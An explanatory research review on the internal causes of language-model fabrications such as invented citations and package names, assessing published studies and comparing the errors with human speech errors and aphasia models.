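# What the structure of model fabrications reveals about their internal retrieval

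## How a wrong name can arise

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and much factual information ends up in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Without a search engine or document at hand, a model can answer only from those weights and the words of the question. It usually answers anyway, and some of its answers name journal articles, court cases or software packages that do not exist. Each of these is a fabricated entity, a named thing that a model presents as real but that does not exist as described. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, a term too broad to help in finding their causes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from five major conferences with that term in their titles and found that only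 35% define it as a confident or plausible error.

Some fabrications blend two real items, some differ from a real item by a word, and some resemble nothing in particular. Quite different faults inside the model can produce the same wrong name, so the form of a fabrication may not show which fault caused it.

Suppose that Ingrid Aasheim, a minor Norwegian botanist, was born in Molde. (Aasheim is invented, but the towns are real.) Almost everything written about her is in one short entry in a regional biographical dictionary. Someone asks a model where she was born, and it answers "Moss". Molde is the target, meaning the item the model should have produced.

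### From the question to the name

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Names often take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

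Every layer has two working parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the end of the question can carry something about "Aasheim". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's hidden state separately and adds to it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers often locate the more abstract processing in the MLP layers.

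After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs again. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different towns on different runs. If Moss has a probability of 40% and Molde 5%, greedy decoding never produces Molde, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty samples will.

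The start of a name matters most. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that Llama-3.1 8B spreads its next-token probabilities most widely at the first token of the answer, and much less widely after it. Once the model has written "Mos", for example, it can still finish with Moss or Mosjøen, but not Molde.

### Four points of failure

In an *encoding failure*, the target never got into the weights, either because the training text lacked the dictionary entry or because the entry left no usable trace. In a *retrieval failure*, the weights hold the target, but the question does not trigger its recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) illustrates a retrieval failure with the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band first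 played at the Boardwalk.

A *selection failure* happens later. Molde is active when the model answers, but so is Moss, where Aasheim taught for most of her life, and the model outputs Moss. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely real counterpart, in which Barack Obama's name occurs so often near Chicago that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. *Filling in* doesn't require an association between the person and the wrong town. The model gives a Norwegian town because the answer has to be one, without drawing on a specific stored item. The paper's example is Brenda Johnston, a name the model has no relevant knowledge about. The model still completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

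These labels overlap. Encoding failure and retrieval failure explain only why Molde is missing, filling in explains only where Moss came from, and selection failure explains both. In a mixed case, the weights store Aasheim's years in Moss but never stored her birthplace. The model then produces Moss through a real association, but Moss has not displaced a stored birthplace.

Cheang and colleagues' main test cannot separate that mixed case from a true selection failure. They blocked attention from the person's name tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They counted an error as associated with the name if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. By this measure, LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The test shows whether the name drove the wrong answer, but not whether the right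 city was active at the time.

Whatever produced Moss, the model could still have answered that it did not know. A *checking failure* means that a wrong or empty result reaches the answer, and it can accompany any of the four. Kim and colleagues show that it is at least partly separate from them. They took questions that two open models had answered wrongly and asked each one again in about ten paraphrases, with varied instructions and decoding settings. In 36% of cases, every attempt was confidently wrong. When they added one more instruction, which permitted "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share with some admission of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The drop somewhat overstates the instruction's effect, because a single "I don't know" under any of the conditions moved a question out of the confident group. But the share of errors that some rewording corrected barely changed,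 from 62% to 64%, which suggests that the instruction mostly affected whether the model stated an answer at all.

Two papers use similar terms for nearly opposite situations. For systems that search documents before answering, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "generation failure" when the model had the right passage in front of it and contradicted it. *MemGuard* (2026), which deals with models that have a long-term memory store, uses "generation-level failure" when the search returned nothing relevant and the model invented an answer instead of abstaining. From here on, "selection failure" means going wrong with the right item active, and "filling in" means inventing with nothing retrieved. These terms replace "generation failure". "Retrieval failure" in document-search systems means that the search did not fetch the passage, whereas here it concerns what the weights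 hold.

### What each account predicts

The four accounts are worth distinguishing because they lead to different expectations about the wrong answer and about what happens when someone asks again, gives a cue (a small part of the target, such as its first letter or token) or offers a list of options.

| | Likeness to the target | Likeness to other real items | Repeated samples | Correct cue | Choosing among options |
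|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No more than chance | Depends on what takes the target's place | Often varied | Helps only by narrowing a guess | Near chance, unless the options give the answer away |
| Retrieval failure | Above chance if part of the target gets through | Swaps or blends where similar items interfere | May change with the wording | Brings the target out | Often succeeds |
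| Selection failure | Related in meaning, not necessarily in spelling | A specific item tied to the subject | Stable if the competitor is strong | Works if it excludes the competitor | Often succeeds, though the competitor still attracts |
| Filling in | Same type only | Typical members of the category, or new forms made of common parts | Varied, unless one default dominates | Another plausible form that fits the cue | Depends on whether the target was stored at all |

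"Interfere" in the table has its sense from memory research: similar stored items disturb each other's recall.

None of these columns is reliable on its own, because a wrong name can resemble the right one by chance. Moss shares its first two letters with Molde, which may mean the model partly retrieved Molde. But Mosjøen and Mo i Rana also start with "Mo", so a model picking Norwegian towns at random would sometimes produce the same match. The chance baseline is how often an error would resemble a real item if the model had retrieved nothing. Without that baseline, the resemblance is weak evidence of partial retrieval, and in a single answer it is almost no evidence.

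A wrong name's stability across samples is a less reliable guide than it seems to whether the name is a guess or a stored competitor. A guess should vary more, and Cheang and colleagues found that in unassociated errors the model spread probability over many possible answers. The results are less clear in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024). They separated errors where the model retrieved too little information about the subject from errors where it retrieved the right answer but failed to select it. Their text reports more uncertainty for the first kind, but their averages show less, 4.54 against 4.76.

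A stable wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for a country's belief in managing its foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. The target was "unilateralism", which the model picked from four options in every ordering. When told that the word begins with u, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples, and in none when asked again without the letter. High certainty doesn't prove ignorance either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors that a model makes with certainty despite having the correct knowledge.

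Cues seem to be the sharpest of these tests. Across 16 open models, Sok and colleagues found that supplying the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random token lowered accuracy in every model. But the cue also narrows the possible answers. So few Norwegian towns begin with "Mol" that a model with no record of Aasheim might guess Molde. Sok and colleagues therefore do not treat a cued correction as proof that the model had stored the answer.

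Recognition has the same weakness. When Xia and colleagues replaced the target among the four options with a wrong word that fitted the definition well, the models chose that word in 27.6% to 41.2% of cases. Some apparent recognition is therefore just working out which option fits the definition.

### Arguing from outputs to causes

This approach is attractive because it requires only a model's answers. OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot inspect the hidden states, but anyone with access can ask questions and collect errors. Researchers have long used human errors in the same way, inferring mechanisms from slips of the tongue and from confabulation, the false memories that some patients report after brain damage.

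Calderon and colleagues used models' outputs to distinguish facts the models had not encoded from facts they had encoded but could not recall. They gave models the original Wikipedia text up to the missing name and had them complete it or answer a question about it. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. Then they asked about the same fact without the surrounding text, in both directions and in different words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could reason first. This suggests that when a strong model gives a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, it is more likely to have failed to retrieve the fact than to have failed to encode it. The odds may be quite different for people who, like Aasheim, are not in Wikipedia.

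A correct completion in such a test is good evidence that the fact is in the weights, but a failed one is weak evidence that it isn't, because another context might have brought it out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that trying more rewordings can move an error from "never recovered" to "recoverable" but never back, and that nobody can verify from outside whether a fact is stored but unreachable or absent.

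Inferring a cause from the form of a single error is even riskier, because several mechanisms can produce one kind of output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59: one mechanism puts the sum at roughly 92, others fix its final digits, and together they give 95. Even examples of a single task need not share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit (a small part of a network that carries out a task) found on one variant of a task often failed on another. In arithmetic, however, no pair of variants was found to need separate circuits. But if different mechanisms can produce correct answers to one task, they can also produce wrong birthplaces that look similar.

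### Looking inside

With open weights, researchers can check this most simply with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. They attribute the failure to the model's "generation capabilities", but the probe worked on hidden states of the question together with a candidate answer. The result shows that the model could tell Molde from Moss once somebody wrote Molde down, which is closer to recognition than to having the target active while answering.

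A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, or that was never hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a small model judge whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. Half were invalid, but the model answered YES to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the model's own probabilities for YES and NO already scored 0.89. The output probabilities therefore largely distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, but the threshold between answering YES and NO was badly placed.

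Activation patching directly tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, inserting a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris. For Aasheim, one could copy a state from a run that begins with the dictionary entry and see at which layer this changes the answer from Moss to Molde.

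A single hidden state mixes many kinds of information, which makes it hard to tell what a patch has carried over. A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers can observe or alter those features one by one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) classes this method as dictionary learning.

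## How fabricated entities are classified, and what resemblance to real ones shows

Most large studies of fabrications use only the models' answers. Researchers collect thousands of names, look each one up in a database or registry, and sort those that are missing. Some classify a fabrication by checking it against the model's training text, and others by measuring how far it is from the nearest real item. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts faulty legal citations by which detail is wrong, such as the case, its name or the page number.

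### Sorting by the training text

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input, as when a summary contradicts its source article. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data, as when a model invents a reference from memory. Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data.

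The paper proposes three sources of error: knowledge that the training data lacked or barely covered, contradictory or noisy text, and modelling error. The test for modelling error used questions generated from Wikipedia pages, which most advanced models have presumably trained on. GPT-4o refused about 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. This design rules out missing training text as a cause, but "modelling error" still covers failures to encode the answer, retrieve it or select it.

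One test for missing knowledge used questions about things that do not exist. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the names made by mixing parts of real ones as real, compared with 18.7% of the names made up by language models. Resemblance to real names may explain the gap, but so may subject matter, because the mixed names were for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, while the others were for businesses, events and products.

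Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large text collections for the facts behind models' errors. They call an error Type A if the correct fact was in the training data, and Type B if the data contained an incorrect fact, or a correct one that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither and the model over-generalised. An error can be both A and B. Their example is a collection in which news articles give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy sites give it as Kenya.

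These types do not correspond directly to the four points of failure. Type A rules out only the simplest encoding failure, in which the model never saw the fact. Type B identifies a possible competitor but does not show whether the model drew on it. Type C is the closest to filling in, but a blend of two stored items would also be Type C, because the blend itself was in no document.

The results differ by subject. When models gave US senators the wrong university, the correct one often appeared in the text collections, which makes these errors Type A. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so there was little sign of Type B. Invented software packages looked more like Type B. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the distinct invented names appeared in the text collections. Ravichander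 and colleagues read some of the matching documents and found names of files in someone's project, of functions in another package, and of packages that the registry lists under a different name.

Many "invented" packages may therefore be names that made sense where they appeared in the training data. But the matches include `container`, `my_class` and `your_module`, which would probably appear in almost any large collection of web text and code. Interpreting the 72% would require searching the same text for equally ordinary names that no model had produced. That figure is also only 21 of 29 names, all from one Llama model. Meta has not disclosed the model's training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched a public web collection instead. OLMo, the only one of the eight models with public training data, had the lowest share of matches, 28 of 73.

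### Distance from a real package

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry lists every package it offers, so it is easier to confirm that a package is fabricated than that a journal article is. Security researchers study package names invented by models because an attacker can register such a name and wait for models to recommend it.

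Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were not in the registries. They computed the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package name, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The distance was one or two for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%.

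Spracklen and colleagues conclude that most invented names are not simple misspellings. The figures support that, but they don't measure how many are blends. For example, `numpy-requests`, a name made up for this report, combines two real package names but is six edits from `requests` and nine from `numpy`. Unless another package is closer, it would be grouped with names that resemble no real package. Conversely, unrelated short names can be counted as similar, since any two four-letter names are at most four edits apart.

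Some inventions are real items of another kind. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python package names were real JavaScript packages. A model may have recalled these names correctly but given them for the wrong language, although npm is so large (about 5.1 million packages at the time) that some names would match by accident. Only 133 of the invented names belonged to packages that PyPI had since deleted. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, similarly checked web addresses cited by ten models and agents, most of which had web search. If an address was dead, they looked for an archived copy, which would show that the page had once existed. Between 3% and 13% of all addresses were dead with no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. For OpenAI's research agent,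 though, about 65% of the dead addresses had once been real pages.

Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. In a revised analysis from November 2026, the models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned, compared with an average of 5.2% for commercial models in the original study.

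The revision lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because the earlier versions had counted correct code as fabricated. Python code often loads a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, Ravichander and colleagues list `rest_framework` among the inventions of Llama-2-70B, but programmers use that name to load a real package, listed on PyPI as `djangorestframework`. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, across eight models, the measured rate for Python rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if names from the language's built-in library are counted as fabricated. Mistakes like these distort any study of how closely fabricated names resemble real ones, because some of the names in the sample are real.

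All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. Of these, 54 are one edit away from a registered package and 81 are within two. Churilov dismisses the second figure because the registries are full, with about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. PyPI had about 573,000 when Spracklen and colleagues did their study, so an invented name could be closer to a real one today without any change in the model. The one-edit figure is better but has the same weakness, because Churilov does not report how many comparable names that no model invented are also one edit from a real package.

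### Naser's audit of references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measured the same kind of distance for academic references. Ten models from seven developers received requests for papers in four fields, and their answers contained 69,557 citations. Naser compared each citation with records in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and gave it a score from 0 to 100:

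score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Naser treated a score of 80 or more as a confirmed real paper and classified the other 29,028 citations (41.7%) as hallucinated. The hallucination rate was lowest for GPT-5-mini (11.4%) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 (56.8%), and it was much lower in language processing and AI (26.6%) than in structural engineering (50.1%). Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning, so these rates are for small and mid-tier systems.

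Naser then divided the hallucinated citations by their best score. The examples in the last column are worked out from the formula.

| Score | Naser's label | Share of hallucinated citations | A citation that would land there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% | A real paper without its subtitle, with the right authors and year (70) |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | A title on the right topic and a matching year (56) |
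| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | The same title without the matching year (36) |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% | A title sharing 4 of 12 words, with nothing else right (20) |

Naser infers from these shares that the main mechanism is "not invention but distortion". On this view, a model usually retrieves part of a stored reference and reconstructs the rest badly.

The largest group does not support this, because it seems to consist mostly of real papers. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for a sample of 225 citations. It found 71 of the 75 "probable real" ones and 8 of the 75 that had scored below 65, so even the lower groups contain some real papers. A missing subtitle can be enough to put a real paper in a lower group. If a title has twelve distinct words and the model gives only the six before the colon, title similarity is 0.5 and the score is 70, even though the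 authors and year are right.

If the whole "probable real" group counts as real, the share of hallucinated citations drops from 41.7% to 17.4%. Near misses then make up about three-quarters of the remaining hallucinated citations, and the case for distortion depends almost entirely on them.

The cutoff also misses some distortion. A reference with the exact title and the right year scores 80 even if every author is wrong, so Naser's method counts it as confirmed.

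### A near miss with nothing retrieved

One of Naser's topics was "seismic design of steel moment frames". Suppose a model has no relevant paper stored and writes "Seismic performance of steel moment frames under aftershocks", while a database contains "Seismic performance of steel moment frames with dampers". (Both titles are made up for this example.) The titles share six of their ten distinct words, so title similarity is 0.6 and contributes 36 points. If the year matches, it adds 20 points, and the invented title counts as a near miss with a score of 56.

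Five of the six shared words were in the request. The year is not much harder to match. One version of Naser's prompt asked for papers from 2020 to 2025, so a random year from that range has a one in six chance of matching any given paper from the same period. Naser's method also keeps the best match from three large databases, and in a busy field some existing title will usually be close.

A score of 56 can also come from real recall. A citation with the right authors and year gets 40 points for those, and a title sharing 4 of 15 words adds 16. A model is very unlikely to guess several authors and the year correctly, so this citation is good evidence that it retrieved something. The two cases get the same combined score. Reporting the title, author and year scores separately would help, since the errors in each field are better evidence of a reference's origin than the weighted sum.

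The same ambiguity affects the audit's most unusual result, that distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's hallucinated citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1–3% for nearly every other model. Naser suggests that OpenAI's newer models go wrong by a different mechanism. The two models also produced more distant chimeras per citation than models in the 1–3% range, so making fewer near copies doesn't explain their high shares. GPT-5-mini produced about 4.2 distant chimeras per 100 citations and GPT-5-nano about 6.8, while even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest error rate, would produce only 1.7 if chimeras were 3% of its errors.

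The difference therefore seems real, but the mechanism is still unclear. An unrelated title with the right authors and year scores 40, and the seismic title without a matching year scores 36. Both are distant chimeras, but only the first suggests the model retrieved anything.

### What a chance baseline needs

Researchers who study slips of the tongue have long corrected for accidental resemblance. Neither Naser nor Spracklen and colleagues report such a correction. To make one, they would need to run the same matching procedure on cases where retrieval could not have produced the resemblance.

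One way to estimate how often invented titles resemble real ones by chance is to compare them with papers on an unrelated topic. If titles invented for structural engineering score 50 or more against biomedical papers, those matches are accidental. The resulting estimate would be a minimum, because biomedical papers seldom contain words like "steel" or "frames".

Papers on the same topic from after the model's training cutoff are a stricter test. The model cannot have stored them, but they use the same vocabulary. The comparison needs some care:

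- The year has to come out of the score, because a later paper would almost never match on it.
- The set of later papers must be as large as the set of earlier ones, since the best match among 10,000 titles is usually closer than the best among 500.
- Papers that circulated as preprints before the cutoff have to go.

The test can also use real titles published after the cutoff in place of invented ones. Matching them against the older literature shows how similar two titles on the same topic can be when neither is a garbled copy of the other. Both sets of titles are matched against the same database, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. However, models may invent blander titles than researchers write, and bland titles match more easily. For packages, the test would use names registered after the cutoff, excluding those that attackers deliberately made one or two letters different from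 a popular package's name.

Given a baseline, the share of near misses can be corrected the way examiners correct multiple-choice scores for guessing. Let *o* be the share of inventions that count as near misses and *c* the share of control titles that do. If inventions made without retrieval are near misses as often as the controls are, at least (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) of the inventions need some other explanation. Excluding the "probable real" group, *o* in Naser's data is about 74%. If *c* were 60%, the minimum would be 35%. If *c* were also 74%, the near misses would be no evidence of retrieval. Nobody has measured *c* for these models, so the claim that they distort more than they invent remains open.

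### Names that come back

Naser also checked whether the same citation recurs, a test that does not depend on how closely an invention resembles a real paper. Each model answered every prompt three times. Only 28.6% of citations that appeared in one run were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in two or three. Similarly, 16.5% of titles produced by only one model were real, compared with 87.4% of those produced by two models and 95.6% of those produced by three or more. Naser attributes this to models recalling stored references reliably but making up fake ones afresh each time.

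Part of this pattern may come from the prompts, some of which gave the models a list of real papers and told them to pick five. Those answers appear to be in the totals, because the overall error rate of 41.7% is lower than the rates for recall from memory of both recent papers (74.1%) and classic ones (55.0%). Models that choose from a list invent few citations. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the papers it had seen. Naser does not say whether the figures for repetition and agreement also include the list answers. If they do, some of the agreement comes from ten models picking from the same list.

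The control condition has a related flaw. Its prompts omitted the request for references and also told the models not to cite anything. That instruction could explain why none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation, which Naser takes as evidence that requesting references induces the fabrication.

A model given the same prompt again will often invent the same package. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same invention returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. This is consistent with Naser, who measured a different quantity, the share of repeated items that were real. The 43% is probably somewhat high for inventions in general, because the sample included only prompts that had already produced an invention, which favours names that come up often.

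Variation between runs is weaker evidence of pure guessing for a paper's title than for a package name, partly because titles are longer. A package name may take only a few tokens, while a title can run to a dozen words, any of which may change. A model could retrieve the same fragment of a paper three times and build three different titles around it.

Agreement between models is just as hard to interpret. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, yet Churilov's five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov offers two explanations. Several models may have learned the same wrong name from web pages that refer to a package informally, which would make it a stored competitor. Or the models may have filled in the name by extending a naming convention too far, as with `@ember/service`, which is a module inside a larger package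 and can't be installed separately. Either process would lead the models to produce the same name.

Models can often recognize package names they have invented. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented packages from their own output and asked whether each was valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama called most names valid. Many of the first three models' inventions therefore involved a failure to check, since the model could reject the name when asked directly. But a model can reject an invented package without having a suitable real one stored, so the test does not show whether it had one.

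## Slips of the tongue and invented words in aphasia

Someone who finds an invented reference in a model's answer usually has to guess which real one, if any, the model was close to retrieving. Researchers who study slips of the tongue can often ask the speaker what they meant to say. *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971) draws on more than six hundred slips that Fromkin, her colleagues and her friends noted over three years. Where she could, she asked speakers what they had been thinking of saying, especially when they had blended two words.

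### What slips leave intact

Most of the slips Fromkin reports involve single speech sounds. "Keep a tape" came out as "teep a cape", and "fish grotto" as "frish gotto". In the second slip only the r of "grotto" moved, which suggests that the speaker handled g and r as separate units. The "ch" of "chapter" is phonetically a t followed by "sh", but Fromkin found no slip in English that split it.

"Frish" and "gotto" are not words, but they follow the sound rules of English, as slips of this kind nearly always follow those of the speaker's language. When a consonant moves from the start of one syllable, it usually lands at the start of another.

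Whole words that change places, by contrast, usually belong to the same grammatical class. The psycholinguist Merrill Garrett collected many such exchanges in the 1970s. *Hesitation and the Production of Verbal Paraphasias and Neologisms in Jargon Aphasia* (Butterworth, 1979) quotes one of them, "You ordered up ending", where the speaker meant "You ended up ordering". The verbs swapped, but the endings "-ed" and "-ing" stayed in place. They would have moved too if the speaker had swapped finished strings of sounds. Garrett inferred that speakers first give words their grammatical roles and only later put the sounds in order.

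Fromkin noted that collections like these have gaps because listeners miss many slips, and she guarded against her own "desire" to hear certain kinds. She was somewhat reassured that about a hundred slips other researchers had found in tape recordings did not differ sharply from hers.

### Two steps to a word

According to *Word Production*, a chapter on models of speech, most researchers accept that finding a word takes two steps. The speaker goes from a meaning to a word, and then from the word to its sounds. Tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people know which word they want but cannot say it, fit this division.

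Gary Dell and colleagues built the best-known computer model of the process. *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* describes its three layers of nodes, for features of meaning, words and sounds. Each node has an activation, a number that rises when connected nodes are active and otherwise fades. Connections run both ways, so words activate their sounds, and sounds also activate every word that contains them. At each time step, the activation *A* of node *j* is

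*A*(*j*, now) = (1 − *q*) × *A*(*j*, before) + sum of [*w* × *A*(*i*, before)] + noise

Here *q* is the share of activation that fades at each step, *w* is the strength of a connection, and the sum covers every node *i* connected to *j*.

A tiny version has four words: cat, dog, rat and mat. A picture of a cat activates three features, "pet", "whiskers" and "purrs", at 10 each. Cat has all three, dog has only "pet", rat has only "whiskers", and mat has none. In this example, *q* is 0.5, every *w* is 0.1, and there is no noise.

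| Step | cat | dog | rat | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Dog and rat are equally active for the first two steps because each shares one feature with cat. By the third step, activation has spread from cat down to its sounds and back up to the words that contain them. Rat contains the "a" and the "t", so it becomes more active than dog. Mat also becomes slightly active, although it has nothing to do with the picture. Without the connections from sounds back to words, dog and rat would both have an activation of 0.79, and mat would have zero.

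After several steps, Dell's network selects the most active word of the right grammatical class, here a noun. It gives that word a large boost, lets activation spread again, and selects the most active sound for each position. Noise can cause an error in either selection.

Clinicians and researchers study these errors with picture-naming tests, where the target word is known. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures. Healthy speakers name about 97% correctly, and most of their errors are semantic or mixed. Aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, produces far more errors. The last column below shows data from 278 people with aphasia, reported in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

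| Error | Example for "cat" | Where Dell's network goes wrong | Average share of patients' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (related in meaning) | dog | First step | 4.2% |
| Sound-based, or "formal" (a real word that sounds similar) | mat | Either step | 11.6% |
| Mixed (related in both) | rat | Mostly the first step | 0.9% |
| Unrelated real word | pen | Mostly the first step | 6.1% |
| Nonword | dat | Second step | 8.0% |

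Of the other responses, 47.3% were correct and 21.9% gave no name. These are averages, and patients varied greatly. One patient made 128 sound-based errors, and another produced 157 nonwords.

Saying "mat" for "cat" can arise in two ways. The network may select the word "mat" in the first step, because the sounds of "cat" have activated it. Or it may select "cat" and then pick the wrong first sound, which happens to make a real word. The error is the same in both cases, so it does not show which step failed, even when the target is known.

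*The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy* uses a scheme for bilingual patients in which invented words may point to a poorly specified meaning. In Dell's network, they arise instead in the link between words and sounds.

### How well the network fits patients

Dell and colleagues' first patient model, from 1997, represented each person's damage with two numbers for the whole network, the strength of its connections and the rate at which activation fades. In *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production*, Foygel and Dell (2000) compared it with a version that weakens the connections between meanings and words separately from those between words and sounds. In the newer version, weak meaning connections mainly lead to wrong words, and weak sound connections to nonwords.

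Schwartz, Dell and three colleagues fitted the newer version to 94 patients in 2006, and it accounted for 94.4% of the variance in their response proportions. A model that gets each patient's share of correct answers right already explains much of that variance, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. A version without the upward connections fitted Italian patients equally well. The naming proportions are therefore better evidence for two steps than for feedback between them. Researchers also disagreed about what a good fit proves. When two critics attacked the 1997 model, Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) replied in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language* that the critique was at odds with how psychologists use models.

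Dell's network, in its basic form, always produces a response, which is another limitation that matters for language models. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* explains how researchers work around this. They take the times a patient said nothing, or only described the picture, and divide them among the five error types in proportion to the patient's other errors. Suppose a patient names 50% of pictures correctly, stays silent for 30%, and makes errors on 20%, half of them nonwords. The adjusted data contain 25% nonwords instead of 10%.

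*Models of errors of omission in aphasic naming* (2004) better accounts for cases where a patient gives no answer. It adds a threshold that a word's activation must reach before the network produces the word, and the most successful models treated failures to answer as largely independent of other errors. If so, the number of wrong names a patient produces depends partly on the patient's willingness to answer. Kim and colleagues' results suggest something similar for language models, since permission to say "I don't know" seemed mostly to change whether a model answered at all.

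### Mixed errors and the monitor

Some mixed errors happen by chance. If a tenth of the animal names that someone might say for "cat" sound like it, about a tenth of that person's animal errors should be mixed even if sound plays no part. Researchers have repeatedly found more mixed errors than chance predicts. Dell's network produces this excess, as the small example shows, because the sounds of "cat" give "rat" extra activation before the network has chosen a word.

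Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer set out a strictly serial model in 1999. As Mascelloni and colleagues summarise it, only the selected word activates its sounds, so the sounds cannot influence the selection. Serial theorists explain the excess of mixed errors through a monitor, an internal check on speech before it is spoken. If the intended word is "cat", the monitor should catch "dog" more easily than "rat", because "rat" resembles "cat" in sound as well as meaning.

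Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a speaker internally selects "dog"-type words 90 times and "rat"-type words 10 times, exactly the chance rate. If the monitor catches 60 of the first type and 5 of the second, listeners hear 30 "dog"-type errors and 5 "rat"-type errors. The mixed errors, which are the "rat" type, have risen from 10% to 14% of the total without any feedback from sounds to words.

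The two explanations make different predictions about people whose monitors don't work. If the serial account is right, these people should not show the excess. Evidence from slips, patients and response times has since moved many researchers towards a middle position, in which sounds feed back to words, but only weakly.

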